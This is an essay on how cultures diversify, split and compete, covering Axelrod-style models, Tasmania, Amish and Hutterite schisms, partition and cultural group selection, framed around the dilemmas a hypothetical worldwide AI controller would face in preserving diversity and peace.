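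In a working-paper version, Axelrod (1995) reported that the number of surviving cultures rises when each feature has more possible traits, and falls when there are more features or when villages interact over longer distances. Adding features has this counterintuitive effect because it makes neighbours more likely to share at least one trait, which in this model is enough for copying to start. With ten traits per feature, the chance that two random neighbours start with nothing in common is 0.9^5, or about 59%, for five features, but only about 21% for fifteen.

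Axelrod's model gives a rather bleak picture of diversity, in which the surviving cultures no longer interact and never change again. A controller that measured diversity by counting cultures would rate this outcome a success. But the lack of change depends on Axelrod's assumption that villages never come up with anything new.

### What happens when people make mistakes

Axelrod suspected that this assumption mattered. In *Potential Extensions of Axelrod's Culture Model* (1995), he suggested adding random changes, which he called cultural drift. (Robin Hanson uses the same phrase for changes in norms that selection no longer constrains.) Axelrod expected these random changes to make cultures more alike. If South takes up one of Middle's habits by chance, the two have something in common, so they start to interact, and the border between them can dissolve.

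Klemm, Eguíluz and colleagues tested this in *Global culture* (2003) by occasionally giving a random agent a random trait. At a low rate of change, the frozen diversity dissolved and nearly the whole grid came to share one culture, but at a higher rate many cultures survived.

Each random change either dies out or spreads to everyone, which takes about *N* ln *N* steps on average in a population of *N* agents. If the next change usually comes sooner than that, unsettled changes accumulate and variety persists; otherwise, the society has time to become uniform again. The threshold is roughly one random change every 20,000 steps for 2,500 agents and one every 14 million steps for a million agents, so a large society needs very little originality from each member to stay diverse.

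The uniform society still moves from one shared culture to another over long periods, and the diverse one keeps shifting. Klemm and colleagues found much the same pattern when agents copied neighbours with whom they had nothing in common, so it doesn't depend on Axelrod's idea that similar agents interact more. The pattern does require small changes, though. When the researchers replaced all of an agent's traits at once, diversity could survive even at a very low rate of replacement, provided that each feature had enough possible traits.

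This is a problem for a controller that has promised value stability, because keeping that promise would mean discouraging unplanned changes. If it made such changes very rare but did not eliminate them, its cultures would slowly merge, according to the model, and it would have lost diversity as well as suppressing originality.

More recent work supports the idea that large societies keep changing. Campos, Reia and Fontanari (2025), in *Non-equilibrium phase transition and cultural drift in the continuous-trait Axelrod model*, replaced the digits with numbers from 0 to 1 and treated two traits as the same if they were close enough. They describe the largest gap allowed as a measure of tolerance. When agents copied perfectly, a limit below about 0.078 left many small cultures, while a limit just above it produced a few huge ones. When agents copied with errors, large grids stayed fragmented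 and never settled.

Flache and Macy (2008), in *Local Convergence and Global Diversity*, changed a different assumption. Axelrod's agents copy one neighbour at a time, but real people notice what most of those around them are doing. Adding this social pressure made diversity much more stable, because a village that picks up a foreign habit by accident soon drops it under pressure from its neighbours. The published version (2011) ends by suggesting that groups may keep the world diverse by discouraging experiments among their own members. If so, a controller that protected every dissenter from social pressure might make each culture freer but also make cultures more alike.

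### An experiment with six ingredients

All of these models assume that no trait is better than another, but some borrowed traits are improvements, such as a plough that works better than the old one. *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) studied this kind of contact with 144 students in Montpellier.

The students played a computer game in which they fought a virus by mixing remedies from three ingredients at a time. They started with six ingredients, which gave 56 possible mixtures. One of these mixtures unlocked a better ingredient, A1, and another unlocked B1. Mixtures with A1 could lead to A2 and then A3, and mixtures with B1 could lead to B2 and then B3. To get any further, players had to combine A3 with B3.

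Each student had 72 attempts and played in a group of six. In 12 of the groups, everybody saw everybody else's results after each attempt. The other 12 groups consisted of three pairs, and for the first 36 attempts each student saw only their partner's results. After that, students took turns visiting another pair for three attempts before returning to their own.

| | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
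|---|---|---|
| Found A3 | 50% | 91.7% |
| Found B3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Found both | 0% | 58.3% |

The fully connected groups did better early on. But once someone found a good path, the others followed, and nobody had much reason to explore the poorer-looking alternative. These groups found their best remedy after only 35 attempts on average. Seven of the 12 partly connected groups found both ingredients, and all seven combined them. In three of the other five, all the pairs had happened to choose the same path, so the visitors had nothing new to bring. In the other two, contact came before the pairs had progressed far enough, and everyone converged on one path.

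Seven successes against none is a large difference for such a small experiment, but it is less surprising given that Derex and Boyd designed the game so that progress required two separate paths. They discuss an earlier experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts in which better-connected groups did better. Its players searched a map and could jump to any point at any time, so a group that had followed the wrong path could easily leave it. Students in Derex and Boyd's game also couldn't forget how to make a remedy, whereas a real group of two people could easily lose a technology.

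Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, added forgetting. They simulated 600 agents in one group or split into 5, 10 or 60 groups. Agents invented things, copied others in their group with occasional errors, and sometimes visited another group. Complicated inventions were harder to copy correctly. The researchers also varied how much an inventor needed to know about other lines of work. For example, to improve on an item of complexity 5, an agent had to know 5, 8 or 13 different items, depending on the setting.

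When inventors needed no outside knowledge, one big group did best, because with 600 potential learners somebody always copied correctly. When they needed a little, five groups of 120 did best, and when they needed a lot, ten groups of 60 did. Sixty groups of ten never did best, because they tried many different things but kept losing anything complicated.

With ten groups and inventors who needed a lot of outside knowledge, the best results came when each agent had a 1% chance of visiting another group at each step. Raising this to 2%, 4% or 10% made results steadily worse because the groups became too similar. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* (Creanza, Kolodny and Feldman, 2017) describes a related model in which inventions also let a population grow. In that model an intermediate rate of migration worked best, so less contact is not always better.

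Some evidence from outside the laboratory comes from the board game Go. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (2025) examines how players have begun their games over the centuries. After the Second World War, openings were most varied when players belonged to many small communities, and variety declined as players joined fewer, larger ones. Much else about Go changed over the same period, including the arrival of very strong computers, so community size may not be the whole explanation.

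### Tasmania

The most disputed evidence about isolation comes from Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia some 10,000 to 12,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the several thousand Aboriginal Tasmanians had a simpler set of tools than people on the mainland. They had stopped making bone tools and eating scaled fish.

In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that they had lost these skills because too few people were left to learn from each other. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. A typical copy falls short by an amount α, but copies vary, by an amount β, and now and then a lucky learner surpasses the teacher. The more learners there are, the more likely this is. The average skill of a population of *N* people changes in each generation by

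−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

Skill holds steady only if the population, *N*, is at least e^(α/β − 0.577). A fairly easy skill, with α five times β, requires about 83 people. A harder one, with α eight times β, requires about 1,670. A population that shrinks from 5,000 to 1,000 would therefore keep the easy skill and gradually lose the hard one, even if nobody became less intelligent.

Critics, notably Krist Vaesen and colleagues in 2016, dispute both the model and the history. People in small societies learn many skills from their parents, not from the best craftsman on the island. The archaeological record is thin, and the Tasmanians may have had good reasons to give things up. For example, they may not have needed fish hooks if they had plenty of seals and shellfish.

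According to Derex and colleagues, some studies elsewhere found that larger populations had more complex tools, and others found no effect. Defenders of the hypothesis reply that the relevant number is how many people share information, which may be far larger than the population of one island or camp. Laboratory experiments mostly show that larger groups retain complex skills better. This makes Henrich's mechanism believable but doesn't establish that it explains what happened in Tasmania.

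A controller should probably take seriously the risk that an isolated society will lose knowledge, because in a small society that knowledge may depend on very few people. *The origins of human cumulative culture* describes a BaYaka population in the Congo who between them knew 32 medicinal plants, though no single person knew them all. If the controller sealed off a community of 300 to protect its way of life, the community could lose parts of it through a few early deaths. The controller could keep a perfect record and reteach lost skills, but then the people would be learning their own tradition from the controller.

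### Different from each other, or different from next door

In *Creative Destruction* (2002), the economist Tyler Cowen argued that trade reduces diversity between societies but increases it within each one. He thinks that much of the worry about contact confuses the two. A visitor from Paris finds fewer surprises in Tokyo than one would have a century ago, but residents of either city can choose from far more kinds of food, music and books.

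Contact between cultures can reduce the variety in the world while giving each person more choice. Suppose ten towns each cook five dishes found nowhere else, so the world has 50 dishes and each person can choose from five. The towns begin to trade, 20 dishes go out of fashion, and every town ends up serving the other 30. The world has lost 40% of its dishes and the towns' menus are now identical, but each person has six times as many dishes to choose from.

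Cowen also pointed out that many arts people now regard as traditional came from trade. Trinidad's steel bands, for example, made their instruments from discarded oil drums. He thought contact with a richer society often sets off a burst of creativity in a smaller one, but can also wear away the distinctive outlook that made the smaller society's art worth having, and then the burst ends.

His main claim seems right for food, music and films, though he supports it with many historical cases rather than measurements. It is less convincing for things people can't combine as easily. A person can enjoy thirty cuisines in a month, but hardly anyone can speak thirty languages, and nobody can be a devout member of thirty religions. When a shared language replaces ten small ones, people in each town may have no more choice than before.

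A controller that had promised to protect "cultural diversity" would have to say whether it meant differences between societies or choice within them. Protecting differences between societies would give it a reason to restrict trade, which would leave the residents of each town with fewer foods to choose from. If it protected only choice within societies, it could keep its promise even as the towns became identical.

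### Setting the distance

A controller with worldwide power could adjust contact between societies by changing distance, bandwidth or migration. It could change *distance* by deciding where to build roads or how cheap to make travel. It could change *bandwidth*, meaning how much people see and hear of other societies, through films, broadcasts and automatic translation. Axelrod suggested adding most of these factors to his model, including mountain ranges, a message broadcast to everyone, and villagers who move.

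Migration can quickly remove differences between cultures. Suppose that 90% of the people in one valley bury their dead, while only 10% do in another valley of equal size. If 1% of each valley's people change places in every generation and keep their own customs, the gap of 80 percentage points takes about 34 generations to halve. If 10% change places, it takes about three. But if newcomers adopt the local custom, the gap can last almost indefinitely. The controller would therefore need to know what migrants do after they arrive, as well as how many there are, and it might be tempted to regulate their behavior too.

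Small changes in contact between cultures could have large effects. *Cultural selection shapes network structure* (2019) describes simulations in which people with few connections had many different skills but were not very good at any of them. When the average person had about five connections, the population suddenly shifted towards fewer skills and much greater expertise. If a controller increased contact a little each year, nothing might happen for decades, and then a great deal of variety might disappear at once. Nobody knows whether real populations have such a threshold, or where it would be.

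It is also unclear what the controller should aim for. Derex and Boyd scored remedies, and in their later model they scored the complexity of inventions. These are reasonable ways to study technology, but no such score exists for a funeral rite or a lullaby. A people whose tools haven't changed for 500 years may have the life they want. A controller that chose the level of contact that produced the most inventions would be treating cultures as if their purpose were to invent things.

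It would make more sense for communities to choose their own level of contact, as the Amish do when they decide which machines to allow. The choice would then pass the test of who may revise a living tradition, because the community's own members would make it. Communities could also choose differently from one another, so one mistake wouldn't affect the whole world. There is some support for this in the models, where partly separate groups did well and the best degree of separation depended on the task.

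One valley may want to trade with a neighbour that would rather be left alone. The controller could let either side refuse, which seems fair to the valleys but harder on the people in them. If a village of 400 votes to keep out foreign films, the controller has to decide whether to stop a sixteen-year-old from watching one. Stopping her would mean enforcing the culture on her behalf and against her wishes, but letting her watch would leave the vote with little effect, because her friends would soon be watching too.

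The choice of how much contact to allow is hardest for people who have had almost none, because a controller can't ask them how much they want without contacting them. The inhabitants of North Sentinel Island, in the Indian Ocean, have made it fairly clear that they want to be left alone by shooting arrows at visitors. A controller could respect that and keep everyone away, but children on the island would then grow up without hearing of antibiotics and would have no way to tell anyone outside whether they agreed with the isolation.

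## How cultures split and whether a controller could allow it

Contact changes existing cultures, but many new ones begin when an old one divides. Splits are the hardest case for a controller that has promised peace, because they often leave two aggrieved groups living side by side. Most splits are peaceful, but the division of Western Christianity in the sixteenth century led to over a hundred years of intermittent war.

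### From a quarrel to two peoples

The Amish began with a quarrel among Swiss and Alsatian Anabaptists, Protestants who baptised only adults. In 1693 an elder named Jakob Ammann insisted that members shun anyone the church had expelled, and even refuse to eat with them. Another elder, Hans Reist, thought it was enough to keep such people from communion. Each side believed it was following scripture. Ammann expelled Reist and several ministers who agreed with him, and later attempts at reconciliation failed. The two groups then came to differ in ways unrelated to shunning. The Amish fastened their coats with hooks and eyes, while the other group, the Mennonites, used buttons, and people in the region nicknamed both groups after their fastenings.

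In many splits, people disagree, both sides claim to be the true continuation of the tradition, they separate, and then they cultivate their differences. Some groups never reach the last step. In *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972), the anthropologist Gregory Bateson describes how half of an Iatmul village in New Guinea would quarrel with the rest, leave and found a new village with the same customs. He contrasts this with the Pilgrim Fathers, who left in order to be different.

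Bateson called the process by which groups drive each other apart *schismogenesis*. In a 1935 essay, reprinted in the same book, he described two forms. In the symmetrical form, each side answers the other in kind, so boasting produces more boasting. In the complementary form, one side's submission encourages the other to be more domineering, which produces more submission. Both forms end in hostility and breakdown unless something restrains them.

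Bateson tentatively suggested several restraints. A squire who plays cricket with the villagers once a year may get on much better with them the rest of the time. Groups that depend on each other for fish and sago have a reason to stay on good terms, and so do groups with a common enemy. A controller could encourage shared games and mutual dependence without forbidding anything. It might also become the common enemy by accident, if both factions came to resent it more than they resented each other. But Bateson warned that their relationship with the outsider could then escalate too, and a controller's relationship with everybody else would be extremely unequal.

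*The Dawn of Everything* (2021), by the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow, treats schismogenesis as a conscious political choice. This goes beyond Bateson's essay, in which governments mostly react to each other without understanding the process. *Schismogenesis and Authoritarianism* (Kowzan, 2024) mentions Athens and Sparta among the book's examples. The book's most detailed case, the Pacific coast of North America, comes from an earlier article.

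*Many seasons ago* (Wengrow and Graeber, 2018) compares the peoples of the Northwest Coast with their neighbours in California. Neither group farmed. On the Northwest Coast, nobles held feasts at which guests had to overeat, burned valuable fish oil to show off, and kept slaves, who could make up as much as a quarter of a population. The northern Californians admired thrift, hard work and slim bodies, and mostly rejected slavery. Their young men gathered wood as a religious act, although carrying it was slaves' work on the Northwest Coast. Californian clowns made fun of greed, laziness and boasting, which looks a lot like a parody of their northern neighbours.

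Ecologists have a rival explanation, based on when each food required work. People on the Northwest Coast lived on salmon, which they had to clean and dry before storing, so a winter store was well worth stealing. Californians relied heavily on acorns, which take little work to store but a lot to make edible, so raiders had less to gain. Wengrow and Graeber reply that Californians were also skilled at fishing and may have favoured acorns partly to avoid their neighbours' way of life. Their reply is plausible but hard to prove so long afterwards.

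In Rossi, de Dijn and colleagues (2024), *Material conditions and human freedom*, Enzo Rossi asks how a region with one culture would come to divide. Schismogenesis explains how neighbours stay different more easily than it explains how they became different. If it does explain the Californian case, a controller that stopped the slave raids would have done something very good, but it would also have removed part of what the Californians were defining themselves against.

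### How much changes at a split

Linguists have tried to measure how much of the difference between languages dates from the time of a split. In *Languages Evolve in Punctuational Bursts*, Atkinson, Meade and colleagues (2008) used lists of basic vocabulary to build family trees for the Bantu, Indo-European and Austronesian languages, with the length of each branch showing how many words had been replaced along it. Languages with more splits in their past should be further from the common ancestor if splits set off bursts of change, but not if words change at a steady rate.

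Suppose every language replaces 20 words gradually and one more at each split. A language with four splits in its history has replaced 24 words, and one with ten splits has replaced 30. The difference is six words over six splits, or one word per split, so 10 of the second language's 30 replacements, a third, happened at splits.

Atkinson and colleagues estimated that bursts accounted for 31% of vocabulary change in Bantu, 21% in Indo-European and 9.5% in Austronesian. In Polynesian, a branch of Austronesian whose speakers settled one island after another, the figure was about 33%.

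A known problem with the method is that a part of the tree with many branches can seem to have changed faster when it hasn't, because researchers have more points at which to detect a change. Atkinson and colleagues corrected for this. Jäger (2018), in *Global-scale phylogenetic linguistic inference from lexical resources*, ran a similar test on 66 families and found no sign of the problem in 43 of them. The seven largest families showed significant bursts, and no family showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. Douglas, Bouckaert and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution is coupled with branching across many granularities of life*, used a newer method that also allows for splits whose other branch left no recorded language, and put the Indo-European figure at 24%.

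But Holman and Wichmann (2016), in *New evidence from linguistic phylogenetics identifies limits to punctuational change*, found no bursts when they used an automated measure of difference and a much larger data set, even though they could reproduce the original result from branch lengths. The answer may also depend on which part of a culture one measures. *Contrasting modes of cultural evolution* found that among peoples who speak Kra-Dai languages, basic vocabulary changed gradually while looms changed in bursts. *Abstract Profiles of Structural Stability Point to Universal Tendencies* (2012) suggested that bursts might explain about half of the change in language structure, though it used a simpler method and the results varied greatly between families. Bursts at splits are probably real in some large families, but no particular percentage deserves much weight.

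Their cause is even less certain. Atkinson and colleagues cite Noah Webster, who wanted Americans to have a language system of their own as a matter of national honour. They also suggest that a small group of founders may change its speech quickly because it is small. *Punctuated Evolution and the Social Dynamics of Language Diversification* (Roberts, Widmer and Mansfield, 2025) adds contact with outsiders and bias in the method as possible explanations, but its results are still preliminary.

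The cause of the burst matters to a controller. If it happens because a group is small, a friendly separation would produce it as well as a bitter one. But if people change their speech to set themselves apart from a rival, a controller that smoothed over every quarrel might also remove their reason to become different.

Even by the highest estimate for vocabulary, about two-thirds of change happens in the long periods between splits. Splits still matter, because if speakers never separate, gradual change alters their one language but never produces a second.

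### Why some splits stay peaceful

The Hutterites, another Anabaptist people, live in North American farming colonies and own nearly everything in common. When a colony approaches about 150 people, it divides, having saved for years to buy land and put up buildings. By tradition, the members divide the families into two lists, everybody packs, and a draw decides which list moves. Since nobody knows beforehand who will leave, everyone has a reason to equip both colonies well.

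This is a good way to divide a farm, but there is usually no quarrel to settle, because the new colony keeps the old faith and rules. Hutterites who disagree about religion have had a harder time. When a colony in Manitoba expelled some members for joining another church, the expelled members sued for a share of its property. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled in 1970 that they weren't entitled to any.

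The Amish split over doctrine, nearly always peacefully. Most Amish congregations worship in members' homes, so there is no church building to fight over, and families who leave keep their own farms. The worst recent exception began when Samuel Mullet, an Ohio bishop, claimed the authority to expel people who had left his settlement, and other Amish leaders refused to uphold the expulsions. In 2011 his followers broke into the homes of other Amish people and cut off men's beards and women's hair.

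The Reformation had almost everything that these splits lacked. Martin Luther's protest in 1517 began as an argument within the Church, but rulers soon took sides and many of them seized Church lands. War broke out between the emperor and Protestant princes in 1546. In 1629 another emperor ordered Protestants to give back Church property taken since 1552. The order widened a war that had killed millions of people by the time it ended in 1648. Religion wasn't the only motive, since Catholic France fought alongside Protestant Sweden.

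| | Hutterite division | Typical Amish split | Reformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and property | Colony buys a second farm beforehand | Families keep their own farms | Both sides claim Church lands |
| Control of a state | Neither side seeks it | Neither side seeks it | Each side has governments |
| Arms | None | None | Armies |
| Authority over the other side | New colony runs its own affairs | Each side may shun but not compel | Many rulers enforce one faith |

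These differences occur together, so we can't tell from the three cases which matters most. The Hutterites and Amish are also pacifists, which surely helps. But Anabaptist origins don't guarantee peace. In 1534 a more militant group of Anabaptists took over the German city of Münster, drove out people who refused baptism and defended the city by force for more than a year. They had weapons and a government, and they believed they were entitled to rule everybody inside the walls.

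### Does separation prevent the next war?

Political scientists have long disagreed about whether separating hostile groups keeps them from fighting again. In 1996 Chaim Kaufmann argued that after an ethnic civil war, separation is often the only thing that works. War hardens people's loyalties, and where the two sides live among each other, people in every village have reason to fear that their neighbours will strike first. If one village arms to defend itself, people in the next think it is preparing to attack. Kaufmann thought that moving the groups into separate, defensible areas would end this fear, whether or not each area became a country.

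Nicholas Sambanis tested the idea in 2000 on a data set of more than a hundred civil wars, about twenty of which had led to partition. He found that partition didn't significantly reduce the risk of another war. Thomas Chapman and Philip Roeder found a more favourable result in 2007 for partitions that created fully sovereign states. Carter Johnson argued the next year that partition works if it separates the groups almost completely, which many partitions hadn't done. Sambanis and Jonah Schulhofer-Wohl re-examined the evidence in 2009 and concluded that partition doesn't generally prevent war.

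The evidence so far seems to favour the sceptics, but there are so few cases that a lot depends on how researchers classify each one. Governments also tend to partition countries after especially bad wars, so a simple comparison may make partition look worse than it is. But the harm to people is easy to see. The partition of British India in 1947 uprooted around 15 million people, and at least several hundred thousand died.

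Czechoslovakia divided peacefully in 1993. The two republics had an agreed border and shared out most federal assets two to one, roughly in line with their populations. Politicians arranged the split without a referendum, and polls suggested that most people in both republics preferred to stay together. A split can therefore be peaceful even when the members didn't choose it.

An AI controller would have less reason than a present-day government to move people apart. Kaufmann's argument depends on villages having nobody they can trust to protect them. If a controller could stop either side from attacking, most of the villagers' fear of attack should fade, and people could stay in mixed towns. A group might still want its own territory for the sake of its way of life.

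### Four choices for the controller

Suppose a religious community of 600 people owns a temple and some farmland worth $10 million. Its members quarrel over doctrine, and 180 of them want to leave.

The controller could prevent the split. Prussia tried something similar when King Frederick William III began merging its Lutheran and Reformed churches in 1817 and later imposed a common form of worship. The authorities jailed Lutheran pastors who resisted, and in 1834 soldiers took over a church in the Silesian village of Hönigern. Several thousand Lutherans emigrated to Australia and North America and set up their own churches. Under a worldwide controller, they would have had nowhere to go. The 180 might keep their beliefs in private, but they couldn't form an independent group, and the leaders of the other 420 would have little reason to listen to people who couldn't leave.

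Mediation would be gentler. The controller could suggest a cooling-off period, or set up the kind of joint business that Bateson thought might restrain a quarrel. Many disputes would probably end there, which is fine if the members would rather stay together. But a mediator with overwhelming power also affects what people ask for. If the controller will later decide who gets the temple, and the 180 suspect that it prefers moderate groups, they may soften their doctrine before they leave. They would then have their own name and meeting place, but they would have written their creed partly to please the controller. Mediation leaves them independent only if they can refuse it without being worse off.

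If the controller decides to *supply land and arbitrate property*, the 180 will have the means to leave, but the controller must choose a rule for dividing what the community owns. Giving everything to whichever side has stayed faithful to the original doctrine would discourage religions from changing, since any group that changed its mind could lose its buildings. British courts applied this rule after most of the Free Church of Scotland merged with another church in 1900 and a small minority refused. In 1904 the House of Lords awarded the minority all of the Free Church's property, on the grounds that the majority had departed from its founding principles. The minority couldn't run it all, and Parliament had to pass a law the next year to divide it.

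Dividing the property by headcount would avoid judging doctrine. The 180 would leave with $3 million, or about $16,700 each. This is much fairer to them than the Canadian ruling was to the expelled Hutterites, but it might tempt people to leave a rich community for the money. A headcount also can't divide a temple that both sides consider holy. The controller could make the two sides share it, or give one side the temple and the other extra land, though neither would please everyone.

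Land from the controller has its own drawbacks. The controller can attach conditions, and a group that depends on it for more land isn't fully independent. Land is also limited. The Hutterites have grown from three colonies in the 1870s to more than 500, doubling about every 20 years. Another 200 years at that rate would produce over 500,000 colonies. The neighbours would object long before that, as they did in Alberta, where the province restricted Hutterite land purchases from the 1940s until 1973.

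Finally, the controller could *disarm the parties and do nothing else*. The 180 would choose their own doctrine and leaders and owe the controller nothing, so this option gives them the most independence in principle. But the majority might change the locks on the temple and refuse to trade with them. A group with its own farms, like the Amish, could survive that, but a poor one might have to give in.

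As the earlier risk calculation suggested, disarmament could be enough for minimal stability, but a controller that had promised social peace would probably also need to deal with property. The best combination seems to be disarmament and a rule for dividing property that everyone knows in advance, ideally one agreed before anyone can tell which side they will be on, as with the Hutterites' two lists. Neither would help a controller that had promised value stability, because even a peaceful change of doctrine can break that promise.

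### A list with no room for newcomers

A controller might handle a split well and still have no provision for the new group. If it has promised to protect a fixed list of cultures, the 420 can keep the old name and its protection, while the 180 are not on the list. Both groups say they are the original, so the controller would have to decide which one the entry refers to.

The Holy Roman Empire, which covered most of Germany, had this problem. The Peace of Augsburg in 1555 let its princes choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism. Calvinism was already spreading but had no legal place in the treaty, and its uncertain status added to the tensions before the war that began in 1618. The Peace of Westphalia in 1648 added the Calvinists and then closed the list again. It also settled many disputes over worship and Church property by reference to the situation in 1624. The settlement helped to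 keep the peace between the three recognised churches, which counts in favour of fixed lists. But it did not recognise the Anabaptists, even though one Anabaptist group, the Hutterites, had existed for over a century.

Recognising every new group that asks rewards people for claiming to be separate. In the 1980s the Ramakrishna Mission, a religious organisation founded by a Hindu monk, asked a court in Calcutta to recognise its followers as a non-Hindu minority, which would have given it more control over its schools. The court agreed, but India's Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1995. The Mission's members may well have been sincere about what made them distinctive, but the law gave them a strong reason to emphasise it.

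A controller's rewards for splitting could be much larger. If it paid every recognised culture $10 million a year, a people of 5,000 could double its income by declaring itself two peoples, and double it again if both then split. Members might invent differences in dress or ritual to qualify, and some of their children would probably grow up believing in them, so the payment rules would have started a real schismogenesis.

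Paying the same amount per person would remove that incentive, and people could join or leave a group without the controller having to decide whether it was a culture. Other benefits, such as a council seat or a veto over the use of a river, are harder to divide per person. If each recognised culture gets its own, a group still gains by splitting. If the controller gives seats and vetoes only to large groups, the 180 have a reason to rejoin the 420, whatever they think of the doctrine.

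## Competition between cultures without war

After groups split, they compete for members, land and imitators. For much of history they also fought, and some researchers think war shaped human societies more than anything else did. If so, a controller that ended war would also end much of cultural evolution, even if it never interfered with any rituals.

### Five ways for a practice to spread

In cultural group selection, practices spread because the groups that have them succeed, most obviously by conquest. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries the Nuer, cattle herders in what is now South Sudan, expanded rapidly at the expense of their neighbours, the Dinka. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, trace the expansion to customs about bridewealth, the cattle that a groom's family gives to the bride's. Nuer customs held larger tribes together,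 and larger tribes could field more fighters. Many of the defeated Dinka joined Nuer tribes.

Groups can also collapse without pressure from an enemy. Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler found in 2003 that American religious communes tended to last longer if they demanded more sacrifices from their members.

Imitation is gentler because nobody has to lose anything. German dye makers overtook British ones in the late nineteenth century partly because they had research laboratories, which British and American companies later copied. But people can copy only what they can see. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* gives the example of rival groups of lobster fishers, who might soon copy each other's radios because the antennas are visible. A good system of bookkeeping is harder to see, so it might spread only if the groups without it failed.

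People can also move to a group that works better. In a 2006 experiment by Özgür Gürerk and colleagues, most players at first avoided a group whose members could punish freeloaders, but nearly all of them eventually joined it because its members cooperated and earned more. Moving is harder outside a laboratory. *Re-examining Balinese subaks through the lens of cultural multilevel selection* finds little evidence that farmers in Bali moved to irrigation groups with better-coordinated planting, and attributes this partly to property rights that made moving difficult. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* notes that migrants who keep their own customs also reduce the differences between groups that selection depends on.

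Finally, some groups grow by having more children than others. In the United States, the share of Protestants who belonged to conservative rather than more liberal churches rose during the twentieth century. Michael Hout and colleagues estimated in 2001 that differences in birth rates explained about three-quarters of the shift.

Of these channels, only conquest requires a war.

### Clans in New Guinea

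*Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (Soltis, Boyd and Richerson, 1995) is the best-known attempt to measure how fast this selection works, based on ethnographers' records of warfare in New Guinea. According to the complexity scientist Peter Turchin's summary in *The New Guinea Puzzle*, the share of clans that died out in each 25-year generation varied among peoples from 1.6% to 31.3%, with a median of 16.7%. For the Mae Enga it was 18%, and one ethnographer estimated that 35% of Mae Enga men died of war-related causes.

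From rates like these, Soltis and colleagues estimated that a practice that helps groups would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most of them. A simple calculation gives similar numbers. Suppose that a share *p* of clans have a useful practice and never fail, that clans without it fail at a rate *e* per generation, and that the survivors fill the gaps in proportion to their numbers. After one generation, the share with the practice is

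*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*)).

The odds that a clan has the practice, *p*/(1 − *p*), therefore grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *e*) each generation. For the practice to spread from 10% to 90% of clans, the odds must rise 81-fold, from 1/9 to 9. At *e* = 0.1 this takes about 42 generations, or a little over 1,000 years. At *e* = 0.2 it takes about 20 generations, or 500 years. At the lowest rate found in New Guinea, it would take nearly 7,000 years.

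Even these figures are optimistic, because clans with a useful practice also lose wars. If 15% of them fail each generation, compared with 20% of other clans, the practice takes about 72 generations, or 1,800 years, to spread, so war is a slow way to improve a culture as well as a harmful one.

A clan could also disappear while most of its members survived. After a typical defeat, they scattered and went to live with relatives in other clans. Richerson and colleagues point out that the theory requires groups to break up socially, and that it works just as well if everybody survives. A controller could therefore forbid killing and still let people leave a failing group for a better one.

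### The case for war

Turchin and colleagues have made the strongest case that war mattered. In 2013 they published a simulation of Africa, Europe and Asia from 1500 BC to AD 1500, in which communities fought their neighbours. The institutions that held large states together took resources to maintain and tended to decay, but states that kept them up won more wars. Chariots and cavalry spread from the Eurasian steppe and made the fighting more intense. The simulation accounted for about 65% of the variation in where large states actually arose. When the researchers removed the spread of military technology, this fell to 16%.

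In 2022 Turchin and another team tested 17 possible causes of social complexity, in more than 100,000 combinations, against a large database of past societies. The best explanation combined more productive farming with new military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry.

New Guinea had constant warfare but no large states, an apparent counterexample that Turchin explains by the island's mountains and thick forest, which kept the fighting small. Clans destroyed neighbouring clans that spoke the same language, but whole language groups rarely died out, and the island still has more than 1,000 languages. On the open steppe, by contrast, one people after another spread across thousands of kilometres and replaced the existing languages.

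This is a reasonable explanation, but it makes war look much less attractive to anyone who cares about diversity. The fighting that helped to build large states also wiped out languages, and New Guinea kept its languages because its wars couldn't do the same. Turchin's studies measure the size and complexity of societies, so they provide little evidence about whether a people's songs or religion would go stale in peacetime. Turchin also doesn't think war is the only force that matters. A 2021 paper he wrote with Sergey Gavrilets includes cultural exchange and selective imitation among the main ways societies drive each other to change.

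### What peaceful rivals can do

Imitation can spread norms much faster than conquest. Boyd and Richerson, in *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* (2002), modelled people who copy successful individuals, including some in neighbouring groups. Collins, in *Boyd and Richerson's group selection*, illustrates the model with norms about drinking. Some people drink despite the long-term harm because they care more about the present. If one village discourages heavy drinking, its members do better, and people next door begin to copy them. Once enough of the neighbours disapprove of heavy drinking, the norm can sustain itself there and spread to the next village.

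If the odds that a village has the norm grow by 10% a year, the norm spreads from 10% of villages to 90% in about 46 years. This rate is hypothetical, but even a rate ten times slower would match the faster New Guinea estimate. Imitation also lets a group combine one neighbour's norm on drinking with another's on lending, whereas a conqueror tends to impose its customs together, good and bad.

Collins asks whether this copying is really group selection, since each person copies for their own advantage. The answer matters to theorists, but a controller could be content either way, because useful norms would still spread without a war.

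In Boyd and Richerson's 2009 model of migration, useful norms spread when people moved to more successful groups, provided that newcomers adopted local ways fast enough relative to the rate at which they arrived. A controller that kept borders open would therefore help useful norms spread, but would start to undermine this process if newcomers arrived too quickly to adopt local ways.

Some evidence also comes from modern economies. In 2018 Patrick Francois, Thomas Fujiwara and Tanguy van Ypersele reported that people became more trusting when competition between firms increased. They found this among workers in more competitive industries, people who moved into such industries, and people in American states where competition had grown. People placed in laboratory groups that faced more competition also became more trusting. The likely reason is that a firm whose staff cheat each other will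 struggle against a rival whose staff don't. Trust is only one part of a culture, but this competition increased it without violence.

### Do cultures need rivals at all?

Many researchers doubt that cultural group selection explains as much as its supporters think. In some versions of the theory, people copy the majority or punish anyone who breaks a local rule, so a group can get stuck with a bad custom that only competition between groups can remove. But Smith (2020), reviewing the evidence in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, finds that people in experiments mostly copy behavior that benefits them, and that they punish others mainly when this is likely to bring them better treatment later.

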